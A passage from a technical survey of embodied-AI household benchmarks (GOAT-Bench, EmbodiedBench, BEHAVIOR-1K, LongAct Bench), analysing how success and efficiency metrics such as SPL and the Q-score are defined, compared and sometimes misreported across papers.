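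where Sᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓᵢ is the shortest distance from the starting point to the goal, and pᵢ is the distance the agent actually travelled. The form is the same as that of ALFRED's path-weighted score, with metres in place of actions and the true shortest path in place of a demonstration.

Suppose an agent has three goals:

| Goal | Shortest path | Distance travelled | Success | Contribution |
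|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 m | 10 m | 1 | 0.8 |
| Piano | 5 m | 30 m | 0 | 0 |
| Picture | 6 m | 15 m | 1 | 0.4 |

Its SPL is (0.8 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.4, and its success rate is 2/3. As in ALFRED, dividing SPL by the success rate gives the mean efficiency of the successful runs, which is 0.6 here.

That division is useful because SPL alone mixes reliability with efficiency. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats an example from Anderson and colleagues. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary, though most people would prefer the second.

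On GOAT-Bench, the ratio of SPL to success rate differs clearly between the first two leading agents. The Skill Chain has the higher success rate on the unseen split, 29.5%, but its SPL is 11.3%, which gives an efficiency of about 0.38. It discards its memory after each subtask, so it has to search again for things it has already passed. Modular GOAT, adapted from the system that the parallel project ran in real houses, builds a map of the home and stores pictures of the objects it passes. Its success rate is 24.9% and its SPL is 17.2%, for an efficiency of about 0.69.

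Each agent's average covers only the goals it found, so an agent that finds only nearby objects can look efficient. The ratio therefore works best for comparing agents with similar success rates.

### What critics object to in SPL

Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the primary measure of navigation and expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar environments. They suggested additional measures, including the distance remaining at the end, the number of collisions, and the time and energy spent, but GOAT-Bench's main results include none of these.

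*StopWatch* (2026) objects that using the shortest path as the reference assumes the agent already knows where the goal is, which is never true when it has to search. The paper adds a variant that replaces ℓᵢ with the distance an expert explorer travels on the same episode. This expert repeatedly goes to the edge of the explored area until it finds the goal. On GOAT-Bench the objection applies mostly to the early subtasks. By the seventh goal an agent may well have passed the object already, in which case the direct route is a fair standard.

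SPL also counts only distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that an agent can pause or turn on the spot without penalty, and that the shortest route may be slower than a longer one with gentler turns. A GOAT-Bench agent can use twelve actions at every doorway to turn in a full circle and look around, and this won't lower its SPL unless it runs out of actions.

A third complaint is that all failures score zero. *Teledrive* (2024) describes a remedy called SoftSPL, which gives credit for how much closer to the goal the agent ended up. It would distinguish an agent that stops 1.2 m from the piano from one that never leaves the hallway. But it also rewards an agent for approaching the wrong piano if the right one is in the next room.

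### Each subtask starts where the last one ended

Most navigation benchmarks give all agents the same set of routes, but GOAT-Bench does so only for the first subtask. For each later subtask, it measures the shortest path from where the agent finished the previous one, whether or not the agent succeeded.

In the example above, the agent failed to find the piano and gave up 6 m from the picture. Had it found the piano, it might have started the third subtask 14 m away and faced a harder search. A failure can also make the next search harder by leaving the agent in a distant corner. Two agents with the same list of goals therefore get different problems from the second goal on, and so do two runs of the same agent.

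A failed search can still help the agent reach later goals. The agent's 30 m search for the piano earned an SPL of zero, the lowest possible, but the agent may have mapped half the house along the way. An agent could in principle give up the first subtask, tour the home for 500 actions, and then take efficient routes to the other goals. With about seven goals per episode, this would lower its score by at most about a seventh. None of the papers here reports an agent built to do this, but any agent with a good memory gets some of the same benefit when a search fails.

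### Erasing the map between subtasks

Khanna and colleagues designed GOAT-Bench partly to measure the value of memory. To test this, they ran Modular GOAT on the seen split with and without erasing its map after each subtask. Erasing the map reduced SPL from 17.6% to 9.4% and the success rate from 26.4% to 21.2%. Efficiency, measured by the ratio above, fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The map mostly saves the agent from repeating searches, but it also helps the agent recognise the right object by giving it more stored views to compare with the goal.

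They did the same to a single network trained on all three forms of goal, whose only memory is its internal state. Erasing that state lowered SPL by only 0.4 points, to 9.0%, and success by only about two points, to 14.9%. In one episode, this network passed a bathroom cabinet on its way to a washer-dryer. When the cabinet became the third goal, the network wandered through new parts of the house and never went back.

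The same network did improve over the course of an episode, from 10.6% success on the first subtask to 20.0% later on. Khanna and colleagues take such gains as a sign that memory is important, but their own erasure test makes that doubtful. The network has nothing to remember on the first subtask, so if memory explained the whole improvement, erasing it should have lowered the average to about 10.6%. The average fell only to 14.9%. Something else must make the later subtasks easier for this network, possibly their starting points. Improvement over an episode is therefore weaker evidence of memory than a drop after erasure.

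Current agents can lose much more from erasure. In their NavHarness program, Zhao and colleagues ran erasure tests on the full unseen split with Opus 5, Anthropic's 2026 model.

| What the agent keeps between subtasks | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Map and written records | 81.5 | 55.0 |
| Records only | 68.9 | 39.8 |
| Map only | 71.8 | 41.8 |
| Neither | 66.8 | 37.4 |

Removing the map lowers success by 12.6 points and removing the records lowers it by 9.7, but removing both lowers it by 14.7, well below the sum of 22.3. Evidently, each can partly replace the other. For example, a note that the piano is beside the glass doors or a map with saved pictures would each be some help on its own.

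The form of the memory also matters. When Zhao and colleagues kept one conversation with the model going for the whole episode, without a map or records, the model found 54.9% of the goals. It found 58.9% when they started a new conversation for each goal, with no memory. They suggest that old goals and observations in the long conversation compete with the current ones.

These results also show that a high GOAT-Bench score is limited evidence about an agent's memory. An agent that keeps no memory between goals can still find two thirds of them, more than most published systems with memory. SPL is somewhat more sensitive to memory, but running the same agent with and without memory gives the clearest evidence.

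### Distorted goals

To imitate real users' dark photographs and unexpected words, Khanna and colleagues added random noise to the goal images, replaced category names with synonyms, and had ChatGPT paraphrase the descriptions. On the seen split, the Skill Chain lost 25% of its success on average, and Modular GOAT lost 53%.

Replacing object names with synonyms hurt Modular GOAT more than the other agents. Its object detector has a large vocabulary but performed poorly on less common words, and the agent can't map an object it hasn't detected. Synonyms affected the networks less because they turn goal names into numerical representations in which synonyms lie close together. Image noise hardly affected the networks. All the agents did considerably worse when the descriptions were paraphrased, although the paraphrases were supposed to mean the same thing.

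Modular GOAT scores higher on the synonym split (33.8%) than on the seen split (26.3%), probably because the synonym split's objects are easier. The noise test gives familiar objects less common names, while the synonym split uses a different set of objects, many with ordinary names such as "armchair", "bookshelf" and "coffee table". The split is therefore a weak test of how well an agent copes with unusual wording, and its higher scores don't contradict the noise test result.

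### Scores since 2024

The first agents' success rates on the unseen split ranged from 12.3% to 29.5%. Modular GOAT's rate rose to 54.3% when it was given object labels from the simulator, which suggested that recognition was the main obstacle. Later systems rely on general models that recognise far more objects. GPT-6 Astra with NavHarness has the highest score on the full split, 83.7%. Its SPL is 62.3%, well above the 50% that Anderson and colleagues expected to indicate good navigation.

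The results between these two points are harder to interpret. The clearest example is 3D-Mem, a 2025 system that stores snapshots of a home and uses GPT-4o to choose which one to go to. Its published scores on the full split are 62.9% success and 44.7% SPL. When *MSGNav* (2025) reran 3D-Mem under different settings, it scored 28.8% and 15.8%.

James and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the agent moves and sees. They say 3D-Mem uses Habitat's own route planner to move the agent between waypoints and gives it a camera with a 120° field of view, while the original robot moves in 0.25 m steps and has a 42° field of view. A planner with access to the floor plan makes no detours around furniture, so its path is shorter, and a wider camera finds objects sooner. James and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since their own single robot reaches only 41.9% success and 14.4%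 SPL under what they call the strict rules. But the rerun also supports their explanation, and a 34-point gap for one system is larger than most of the improvements papers report over earlier systems.

The other large difference is between the full split and a subset. To save time and model fees, many teams run only the first episode in each of the 36 homes, 278 subtasks in total. *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both. Its system, HGR, predicts what lies beyond the explored area, and when a prediction turns out wrong, it deletes everything it inferred from that prediction. In one case, it had misidentified a mirror as the entrance to a bedroom and predicted furniture inside. HGR finds 72.4% of the goals on the subset and 64.1% on the full split, and its lead over 3D-Mem falls from 3.3 points on the subset to 1.2 on the full split.

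Chen et al. report 2,780 subtasks in the full split, but Zhao et al., James et al. and Xiao et al. all count 2,669. The higher figure is exactly ten times the 278 subtasks in the subset, so it may be an estimate rather than a count. Chen et al. also say they re-implemented 3D-Mem for the comparison, but the scores they list are identical to the published ones.

*AstraNav-Memory* (2025) instead trained a small model on navigation, with compressed images of past views as its memory. It reached 62.7% success and 56.9% SPL, which are 15.5 and 29.2 points higher than the previous best trained system, MTU3D. These scores imply an efficiency of 0.91, so its successful routes were close to the shortest possible. That is surprisingly high for an agent that has to search, and Modular GOAT reached only 0.76 even with perfect object labels. AstraNav-Memory may be very good at guessing where things are,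 but anyone comparing it with other systems should first check that they measure distance in the same way.

The table also includes HIMM, *GSMem*, *STEGNav* and CGFM-Nav, all from 2026. Scores are percentages on the unseen split. Some come from the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, and MSGNav's subset score comes from Xiao and colleagues.

| System | Date | Success, full | SPL, full | SPL / success | Success, subset |
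|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular GOAT | 2024 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 0.69 | – |
| Skill Chain | 2024 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 0.38 | – |
| 3D-Mem | 2025 | 62.9 | 44.7 | 0.71 | 69.1 |
| MSGNav | Nov 2025 | 52.0 | 29.6 | 0.57 | 60.0 |
| AstraNav-Memory | Dec 2025 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 0.91 | – |
| HIMM | Feb 2026 | – | – | – | 72.8 |
| GSMem | Mar 2026 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 0.70 | – |
| HGR | Apr 2026 | 64.1 | 50.1 | 0.78 | 72.4 |
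| AnyGoal, one robot | Jun 2026 | 41.9 | 14.4 | 0.34 | – |
| AnyGoal, two robots | Jun 2026 | 52.4 | 12.7 | 0.24 | – |
| STEGNav | Aug 2026 | 66.3 | 39.7 | 0.60 | – |
| CGFM-Nav | Aug 2026 | – | – | – | 63.0 |
| NavHarness, GPT-4o | Sep 2026 | 78.3 | 57.1 | 0.73 | 77.6 |
| NavHarness, GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 83.7 | 62.3 | 0.74 | – |

The subset looks six to eight points easier for 3D-Mem, MSGNav and HGR, but NavHarness scores slightly higher on the full split, so no fixed correction can convert between subset and full-split scores. The subset also has only 278 subtasks, so chance alone can move a score of 72% by about five points either way, and more if failures cluster in certain homes. HIMM's lead of 0.4 points over HGR is therefore too small to show that HIMM performs better.

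Papers even differ in how they average success. *SSMG-Nav* (2026) calculates the success rate within each episode, then averages over episodes, so a goal in a five-goal episode counts twice as much as one in a ten-goal episode. *STEGNav* excludes MSGNav from its SPL comparison, citing a difference in protocol between the two papers.

Comparisons are most reliable when one team changes one thing. James and colleagues, for example, kept their program fixed and added robots that share a map. A second robot raised success from 41.9% to 52.4% but lowered SPL from 14.4% to 12.7%, because its travel counts too. Another example compares models with and without NavHarness, which raised GPT-6 Astra's SPL from 40.1% to 62.3% and its efficiency from 0.62 to 0.74. Zhao and colleagues also had their agent work out its position from its camera, while the other systems in their comparison get theirs from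 the simulator, so easier access to position data is unlikely to explain the agent's lead.

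## EmbodiedBench: one success rate across four environments

ALFRED measures how often an agent moves and changes objects correctly, and GOAT-Bench measures how often it finds them. EmbodiedBench tests the same general model in four environments, which cover household chores, navigation and work with a robot arm, and reports a success rate for each environment. The environments differ in their actions, step limits and success conditions, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

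| Environment | Tasks | Actions | Step budget | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | 171 to 298 named skills | 30 | All goal conditions hold |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | 70 named skills | 30 | All goal conditions hold |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | 8 small movements | 20 | The robot is within a set distance of the target |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | Gripper poses | 15 | The result passes the test for that type of task |

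### EB-ALFRED and its repaired simulator

EB-ALFRED keeps ALFRED's seven task types and PDDL goal conditions but changes the actions. Each action pairs one of eight kinds of skill (find, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice) with an object name. The agent does not have to mark pixels or steer around furniture, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the right skills in the right order.

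The simulator code comes from LoTa-Bench, a text-only benchmark for language-model planners that Choi and colleagues released in 2024. Yang and colleagues found that LoTa-Bench could not handle two objects of the same class, so it left out ALFRED's Pick Two & Place tasks. They restored this seventh task type by adding numbers to the object names, so an agent can ask for "cabinet 2". They also merged all the "put down" actions into one, since the robot can hold only one object at a time.

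The "put down" fault that made correct plans fail at the sink also came from LoTa-Bench's code. Because washing happens at the sink too, the fault may have disrupted some cleaning tasks as well. Yang and colleagues do not report how many outcomes their repairs changed, so it is hard to correct older LoTa-Bench scores for the fault.

### EB-Habitat: looking for things

EB-Habitat adapts Language Rearrangement, a 2023 benchmark that runs in the Habitat 2.0 simulator and has 282 instruction templates. A typical task is to find a toy airplane and move it to the right counter. The agent has the same 70 skills in every episode, for navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing. As in EB-ALFRED, a program checks PDDL goals.

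The main difference between EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat is how the agent reaches an object. In EB-ALFRED it can go straight to any object in the room by naming it, so moving an airplane would take four actions: find the airplane, pick it up, find the counter, put it down. In EB-Habitat it can navigate only to receptacles, such as tables, counters and sofas, so it has to guess where the airplane is, go there, and try somewhere else if it's wrong. Each visit uses one of the 30 steps. An EB-Habitat score therefore depends partly on searching, which the simulator mostly does for the agent in EB-ALFRED.

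### EB-Navigation: getting close in twenty steps

In EB-Navigation, the robot has to reach an object in an AI2-THOR room. It can move 0.25 m forward, backward, left or right, turn 90° to either side, and tilt its camera 30° up or down. Twenty steps cover at most 5 m, and each turn uses one of them. By comparison, a GOAT-Bench agent has enough actions to travel 125 m for each goal. To keep the tasks valid, Yang and colleagues chose targets that are in the open and can be reached by a robot on the floor.

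The agent succeeds when it comes within a "specified distance" of the target, but the paper doesn't give that distance. The data for each task include the coordinates of the target's centre, and the program probably measures from there. If so, the measured distance could be greater for a robot touching a large sofa than for one standing beside a small lamp.

EB-Navigation's eight actions do not include a stop command. The program ends the episode when the robot is close enough, so an agent can succeed without recognising that it has arrived. In GOAT-Bench, the same run would fail unless the agent called STOP. EB-Navigation also has no equivalent of SPL, so a detour does not lower the score if the robot still arrives within the 20 steps.

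### EB-Manipulation: moving a gripper

EB-Manipulation extends VLMBench, a 2022 benchmark for robot arms. The simulated arm, a Franka Emika Panda, stands at a table holding coloured stars, moons, cubes and containers. The four types of task are putting an object into a container, stacking objects, fitting a shape into a shape sorter, and wiping the table.

Each action gives the pose that the gripper should reach next, with positions on a scale from 0 to 100 and angles in units of 3°. Yang and colleagues chose these whole-number scales because language models have little training in direct control of an arm. One of their worked examples puts a star at position (50, 42, 17) into a yellow container at (70, 43, 17). Leaving out the angles, the plan is:

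| Action | Gripper position | Gripper | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 42, 17 | open | Reaches the star |
| 2 | 50, 42, 17 | closed | Grips it |
| 3 | 47, 41, 26 | closed | Lifts it |
| 4 | 69, 39, 24 | closed | Carries it over the container |
| 5 | 69, 39, 24 | open | Drops it in |

A motion-planning program works out how the arm moves between poses. The model also receives the objects' coordinates as text, so it does not need to judge distances from the picture. It still has to match "the star" to the right set of coordinates and choose a suitable height and angle for the gripper. These actions are lower-level than "pick up the star" but higher-level than controlling the arm's joints.

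The success conditions come from VLMBench, and Yang and colleagues do not restate them. Their paper therefore does not specify how far off centre a stacked object may be or how much of the table the arm must wipe. They report partial credit only for the two household environments, where the PDDL goals divide naturally into separate conditions.

### Six subsets with shared names

EmbodiedBench also divides its tasks by the ability they are meant to test. The base subset has plain instructions. The common-sense subset describes objects indirectly, the complex-instruction subset adds context, and the spatial-awareness and visual-appearance subsets identify objects by position or appearance. The long-horizon subset has tasks that need many actions. EB-Navigation has no spatial-awareness subset, and EB-Manipulation has no long-horizon subset.

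EB-ALFRED's base subset has 50 tasks that an expert can finish in fewer than 15 steps. The long-horizon subset has another 50 that take more than 15. The spatial and visual subsets draw on existing ALFRED instructions that mention relative positions, colours or shapes. The common-sense and complex-instruction subsets are mostly base tasks that GPT-4o reworded.

One base task is to put washed lettuce in the refrigerator. The common-sense version replaces the lettuce with a "leafy green vegetable" and the refrigerator with something that keeps it fresh for several days. The complex version names both objects and adds that the lettuce will then be ready for "any delightful recipe ideas you have". The robot's job is the same in all three, so an agent that can't wash the lettuce will probably fail all of them. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted the 300 EB-ALFRED episodes into only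 130 groups that share an ALFRED task or an identical instruction.

The other environments have subsets with the same names but different contents. For EB-Habitat, Yang and colleagues regrouped the test sets of Language Rearrangement. EB-Habitat's base subset combines new scenes, new objects and rephrased instructions, and its complex subset includes conditional instructions, such as moving a bowl to the sofa if the fridge is open, or a hammer otherwise. In EB-Navigation, GPT-4 reworded 60 base tasks to make the common-sense and complex subsets. The "long horizon" tasks there start with the target out of view, so they test searching more than long plans.

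These differences affect the results. In EB-ALFRED, six of the eight proprietary models scored higher on complex instructions than on base ones, so the added text evidently did little to lower their scores. In EB-Habitat, all eight scored lower on complex instructions, by 18 to 44 points. A model's score on complex instructions in one environment therefore does not reliably predict its score for the same ability in another.

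### From image to plan

All the models ran inside the same agent program that handled the tomato task. After the first call, the program also gives the model its earlier actions and the simulator's responses. The model must answer in JSON, a structured text format. It describes the image, reflects on what has happened so far, reasons about the task, and sets out a plan, first in words and then as a list of actions.

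Planning several actions at once saves money by reducing the number of model calls. GPT-4o averaged 4.4 calls for 16.3 actions in EB-ALFRED and 2.6 calls for 12.9 actions in EB-Manipulation. But the model cannot react to what happens in the middle of a plan unless an action fails. The navigation prompt includes a warning about this and an instruction to plan about two actions at first and five or six in later plans.

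The prompt gives the model a good deal of help. For navigation, it recommends moving forward and sideways, and turning only when the target is out of view. For household tasks, it includes ten worked examples. Without them, success on EB-ALFRED's base subset dropped from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to around 40%. A team that shortens the prompt could lower its score by more than the gap between a strong and a middling model.

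Models also make errors in following the required format. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues counted about eight formatting errors per EB-ALFRED episode for InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model that completed 2% of the tasks. GPT-4o made fewer than one per hundred episodes. Formatting errors alone do not explain the scores, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 1.5 per episode and Qwen2-VL-7B made 1.7, but Claude completed 64% of the tasks and Qwen completed 1.7%.

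To save computing costs, Yang and colleagues end an episode after more than ten invalid actions or an empty plan. A model usually returns an empty plan when it has wrongly assessed the task as complete, and they found that it then tends to keep returning empty plans. A low average number of steps can therefore mean that an agent is efficient or that its episodes were cut short.

### Results from 2025

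Of the 24 models in the final version of the paper, eight are proprietary and 16 are open. The table shows success rates for some of them, in percent.

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7 | 58.7 | 45.0 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
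| InternVL3-78B | 39.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 26.3 |
| Ovis2-34B | 28.7 | 37.0 | 45.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average over the two household environments, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in one of them, EB-ALFRED. GPT-4o led in navigation and manipulation. In manipulation, it succeeded at 66 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at 65.

A model's success rate in one environment is a poor predictor of its success rate in another. InternVL3-78B, an open model, was 25 percentage points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in EB-ALFRED but nine points ahead of it in navigation. Gemini 1.5 Pro was close to the best models at household chores but completed fewer than half as many navigation tasks as GPT-4o. A single success rate over all 1,128 tasks would hide these differences. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would each score between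 51% and 53%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models do well at high-level tasks and struggle with low-level ones, especially manipulation. The evidence is strong for manipulation, where no model reached 30%, but weaker for navigation. GPT-4o scored slightly higher in navigation than in EB-ALFRED, and several open models scored much higher. The comparison also depends on the benchmark's design, since a larger step budget or a looser distance threshold would raise the navigation scores without any change in the models.

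EmbodiedBench also calls long-horizon planning the most challenging subset. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96% on base tasks to 58% on long ones, and GPT-4o fell from 86% to 64%. However, both did worse on the spatial subset, scoring 38% and 36% respectively. In EB-ALFRED, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70% on long tasks, as high as on any other subset. The claim fits EB-Navigation better, where Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 56.7% on base tasks to 5% on long ones, in which the target starts out of view.

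Some figures changed between versions of the paper. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's navigation score is 45.0% in the preprint and 40.0% in the final version, so it helps to give the version when quoting an EmbodiedBench result.

### Why GPT-4o failed

Yang and colleagues examined 110 of GPT-4o's failed episodes, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation, because a success rate doesn't show why an episode failed. They sorted the mistakes by where in the model's answer they occurred. Perception errors are mistakes in describing the image. Reasoning errors include failing to learn from an earlier mistake and stopping too soon. Planning errors are faults in the actions.

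| Type of error | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4% | 33% |
| Reasoning | 41% | 23% |
| Planning | 55% | 44% |

In EB-ALFRED, the most common planning errors were leaving out a necessary step (23% of all errors) and trying something impossible (22%). In an example on the project page by Yang and colleagues, the agent had to find a second book but kept handling the first one. A further 17% of errors came from overlooking an earlier mistake, and 13% from ending the task too early. Perception errors made up a small share partly because "find" takes the robot to an object whether or not the model has spotted it.

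In EB-Manipulation, 42% of errors were inaccurate gripper poses, and another 22% were failures to recognise an object or its properties, such as its colour. Knowing the coordinates of every object does little to help a model that picks the wrong object or holds the gripper at the wrong angle.

For navigation, the preprint describes similar problems without giving percentages in the text. Models failed to detect a target that was in the image, or reported one that was not there. Some chose the right direction but took three steps when two would have been enough. In one episode, GPT-4o identified a countertop as an obstacle but did not try to go around it.

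These percentages describe the sample better than they describe GPT-4o's failures as a whole, because taking ten failures from each subset overrepresents the easier subsets, which have fewer failures. The analysis seems to count several errors in some episodes, since the smallest category in EB-ALFRED is 1%, and one episode out of 60 would be 1.7%. It also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model chose its actions.

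### Scores in 2026

The highest scores now come from agents with more help than the original ones had. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* reports best averages of 77% in EB-Habitat and 85% in EB-Navigation, in addition to its 92% in EB-ALFRED. Tools helped less with manipulation, where they raised success by only seven points on average and made some models slightly worse. They added just one point on EB-ALFRED's long-horizon tasks.

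Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, with and without notes from past episodes. In each of three rounds, their agent first attempted 200 of an environment's 300 episodes. A program turned the records of these attempts into notes with advice on smaller goals, such as how to pick up a hammer, and the agent then used the notes on the other 100. With the notes, its success rate in EB-Habitat rose from 50.0% to 68.0%. It solved 62 episodes that it had failed without them and failed eight that it had solved without them. It also made more than twice as many calls to the model per episode, with about twice as much text to process.

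| Agent | Addition to the model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 model in each environment | – | 67.7 | 68.0 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | – | 54.7 | 50.0 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with notes | Advice from 200 other episodes | 68.3 | 68.0 | – |
| Best agents with tools | External tools | 92 | 77 | 85 |

With notes, the Qwen model matches the best models of 2025, but those models had no chance to practise. Gu and colleagues grouped different wordings of the same ALFRED task so that the agent could not practise on a reworded copy of a test task, though it could still practise in the same rooms. The fairer comparison with the 2025 models uses the Qwen model's score without notes, which is 54.7% in EB-ALFRED, close to GPT-4o's 56.3%.

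Other papers change how much the agent can learn before the test. *EmbodiSkill* (2026) gives its agent 1,000 training tasks each for EB-Habitat and EB-Navigation. When Gu and colleagues ran the same method with 200 practice episodes, it raised the Qwen model's success in EB-Habitat by only 2.3 points. The amount of practice may account for part of any larger gain, so reports of this method's scores should include the number of training tasks.

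*RoboAgent* (2026) goes further and trains the model itself on ALFRED's training set, then lists its EB-ALFRED results in the same table as those of untrained models such as GPT-4o. The training set includes the rooms used in the test, though not the test tasks, so a trained model's EB-ALFRED score may partly reflect the advantage that ALFRED's first networks had in familiar rooms. EB-ALFRED has no tasks in unseen rooms that could be used to check this.

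*BrainMem* (2026) stays closer to the original. It adds a memory that develops over time but keeps the step budgets, the image size and the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per answer. That limit might cut off newer models, many of which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but raising it would change the test. The paper also describes success as reaching the goal and completing all the required object interactions. If the program applies this definition literally, it is stricter than checking the goal alone.

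In EmbodiedBench's own competition, the program around the model is part of the entry. The rules from EmbodiedBench (2026) let teams rewrite the prompt, the memory and the replanning, but not the simulator or the scoring code. Open models must have fewer than ten billion parameters, and commercial models are not allowed. The main score is the average success rate on EB-ALFRED and EB-Navigation, and ties go to the team with fewer steps per episode. This tie-break can favour a team whose agent gives up sooner on the tasks it fails.

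No one seems to have published results for the newest proprietary models on the original four environments. The closest substitute is a study by Huang and colleagues, which used other collections of tasks with their own budgets. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks and 41.8% of the manipulation tasks, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 70.1% and 44.0%. Both show the same kind of gap between planning and manipulation as the 2025 models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored nearly the same on both, with 48.4% in planning and 47.8% in manipulation, the highest manipulation score of the ten models in the study.

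## How other household benchmarks define success

ALFRED, GOAT-Bench and EmbodiedBench judge an attempt mainly by a few facts about the home or the robot when the attempt ends. Other household benchmarks keep this idea but modify it. Some have longer goals or split success into stages. Others require things to be done in a certain order, change the task halfway through, or include questions for the agent afterwards.

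### BEHAVIOR-1K: logical goals over object states

BEHAVIOR-1K (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 1,000 everyday activities from a team led by Stanford University. The team chose most of them by asking 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted robots to do. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest, and playing games lowest.

The activities run in OmniGibson, which simulates liquids, cloth, temperature and dirt as well as solid objects, so success conditions can refer to all of these. Li and colleagues calculate that Habitat 2.0, the simulator behind EB-Habitat, could support only 23% of the activities.

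Crowd workers wrote the starting and goal conditions in BDDL, a logical language similar to PDDL. The project's earlier set of 100 activities, *BEHAVIOR* (2021), already used BDDL. In the gift-basket task, for example, all the candles must end up inside the baskets, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *call for participation*.

BDDL can also leave open which object goes where. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) includes a goal that pairs apples with jars. With two of each, the agent can put apple 1 in jar 1 and apple 2 in jar 2, or the other way round.

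The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition, ranks entries by a partial score called the Q-score. Suppose a goal has several acceptable versions, and version v has Kᵥ conditions, of which kᵥ hold at the end of the episode. The score uses the version that fits best:

Q = max over v of (kᵥ / Kᵥ).

An agent that puts both apples in jar 1 has met one of two conditions under either version, so its Q-score is 0.5. Full success requires meeting every condition, as in ALFRED.

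In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the robot has no "pick up" command and must control its arms and grippers many times a second. The challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2026 limit an episode to 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) gives the 2025 limit as twice the average. The organisers also measure simulated time and how far the robot and its hands move, but they use these figures only to break ties.

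### When the Q-score and the success rate disagree

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists both scores for 2025, on public test episodes and on hidden ones. These are the top four teams:

| Team | Full success, public | Q-score, public | Full success, hidden | Q-score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2% | 0.26 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 14.4% | 0.18 | 11.4% | 0.25 |
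| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0% | 0.19 | 10.8% | 0.16 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 12.8% | 0.17 | 7.6% | 0.12 |

On the public episodes, the winning team completed the fewest tasks of the four teams but had the highest Q-score. On the hidden episodes, its completion rate was less than two percentage points above SimpleAI Robot's, but its Q-score was ten points higher. The Q-score gap comes from the failed episodes, where the winner met about 16% of the goal conditions on average and SimpleAI Robot met about 6%. For someone who needs the whole task finished, the two teams performed almost equally well on the hidden episodes.

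Four other teams scored exactly zero. If many goal conditions held from the start, even a robot that did nothing would earn some credit, so BEHAVIOR probably has less of the unearned credit that may affect ALFRED's partial score. (This assumes that those four robots ran at all.)

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge has 100 tasks, including the 50 from 2025. Scores have risen quickly. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 41.4% full success and a Q-score of 0.62 for its system on the first 50 tasks, using public episodes. The best public results in 2025 were 14.4% and 0.26, under the looser time limit.

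Tasks with the same Q-score can have very different rates of full success. In the same paper, spraying fruit trees and tidying a bathroom both scored 0.70. The robot finished the spraying in seven of ten episodes, so it must have earned nothing in the other three. It finished the bathroom in two, and the rest of that score was partial credit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry of 2026, reports a Q-score of 0.35 for chopping wood in three rounds of validation, with a full success rate of 10% in one round and zero in the other two.

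### Penalties for dropping things

A BEHAVIOR goal covers only the objects it mentions, so a robot can knock a chopping board to the floor while packing a lunchbox without losing credit. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) adds conditions for such supporting objects. The robot may touch them, but it loses credit for an object that falls or moves more than 10 cm. A separate part of the score reduces credit for goal objects that the robot handles unsafely.

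The lunchbox task has six goal conditions and two supporting objects. In one run, the robot met four conditions but dropped the board, one of the supporting objects, so its score was (4 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.625. The score would have been 0.75 if the board had stayed in place.

Under this formula, a robot that never moves still scores 2/8, or 0.25, because it leaves both supporting objects alone. Subtracting a penalty for each accident would avoid this.

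### LongAct Bench: a checklist for a whole routine

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Do the Chores*, present LongAct Bench, where one instruction combines about nine goals. In one example, the agent has to set up a place to study by putting a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, fetching coffee and switching on the lamp. The 300 episodes take place in computer-generated AI2-THOR homes with several rooms.

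For each episode, annotators listed the required final position and state of every relevant object, such as whether a door is closed, a lamp is on, food is cooked or a cup is full. The episode succeeds if every listed object is correct, and goal-condition success is the share of listed objects that are correct. Leaving a fridge open can therefore fail an episode, but only if an annotator listed the fridge. ALFRED's goals don't cover this kind of error.

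| Agent | Goal-condition success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, with keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
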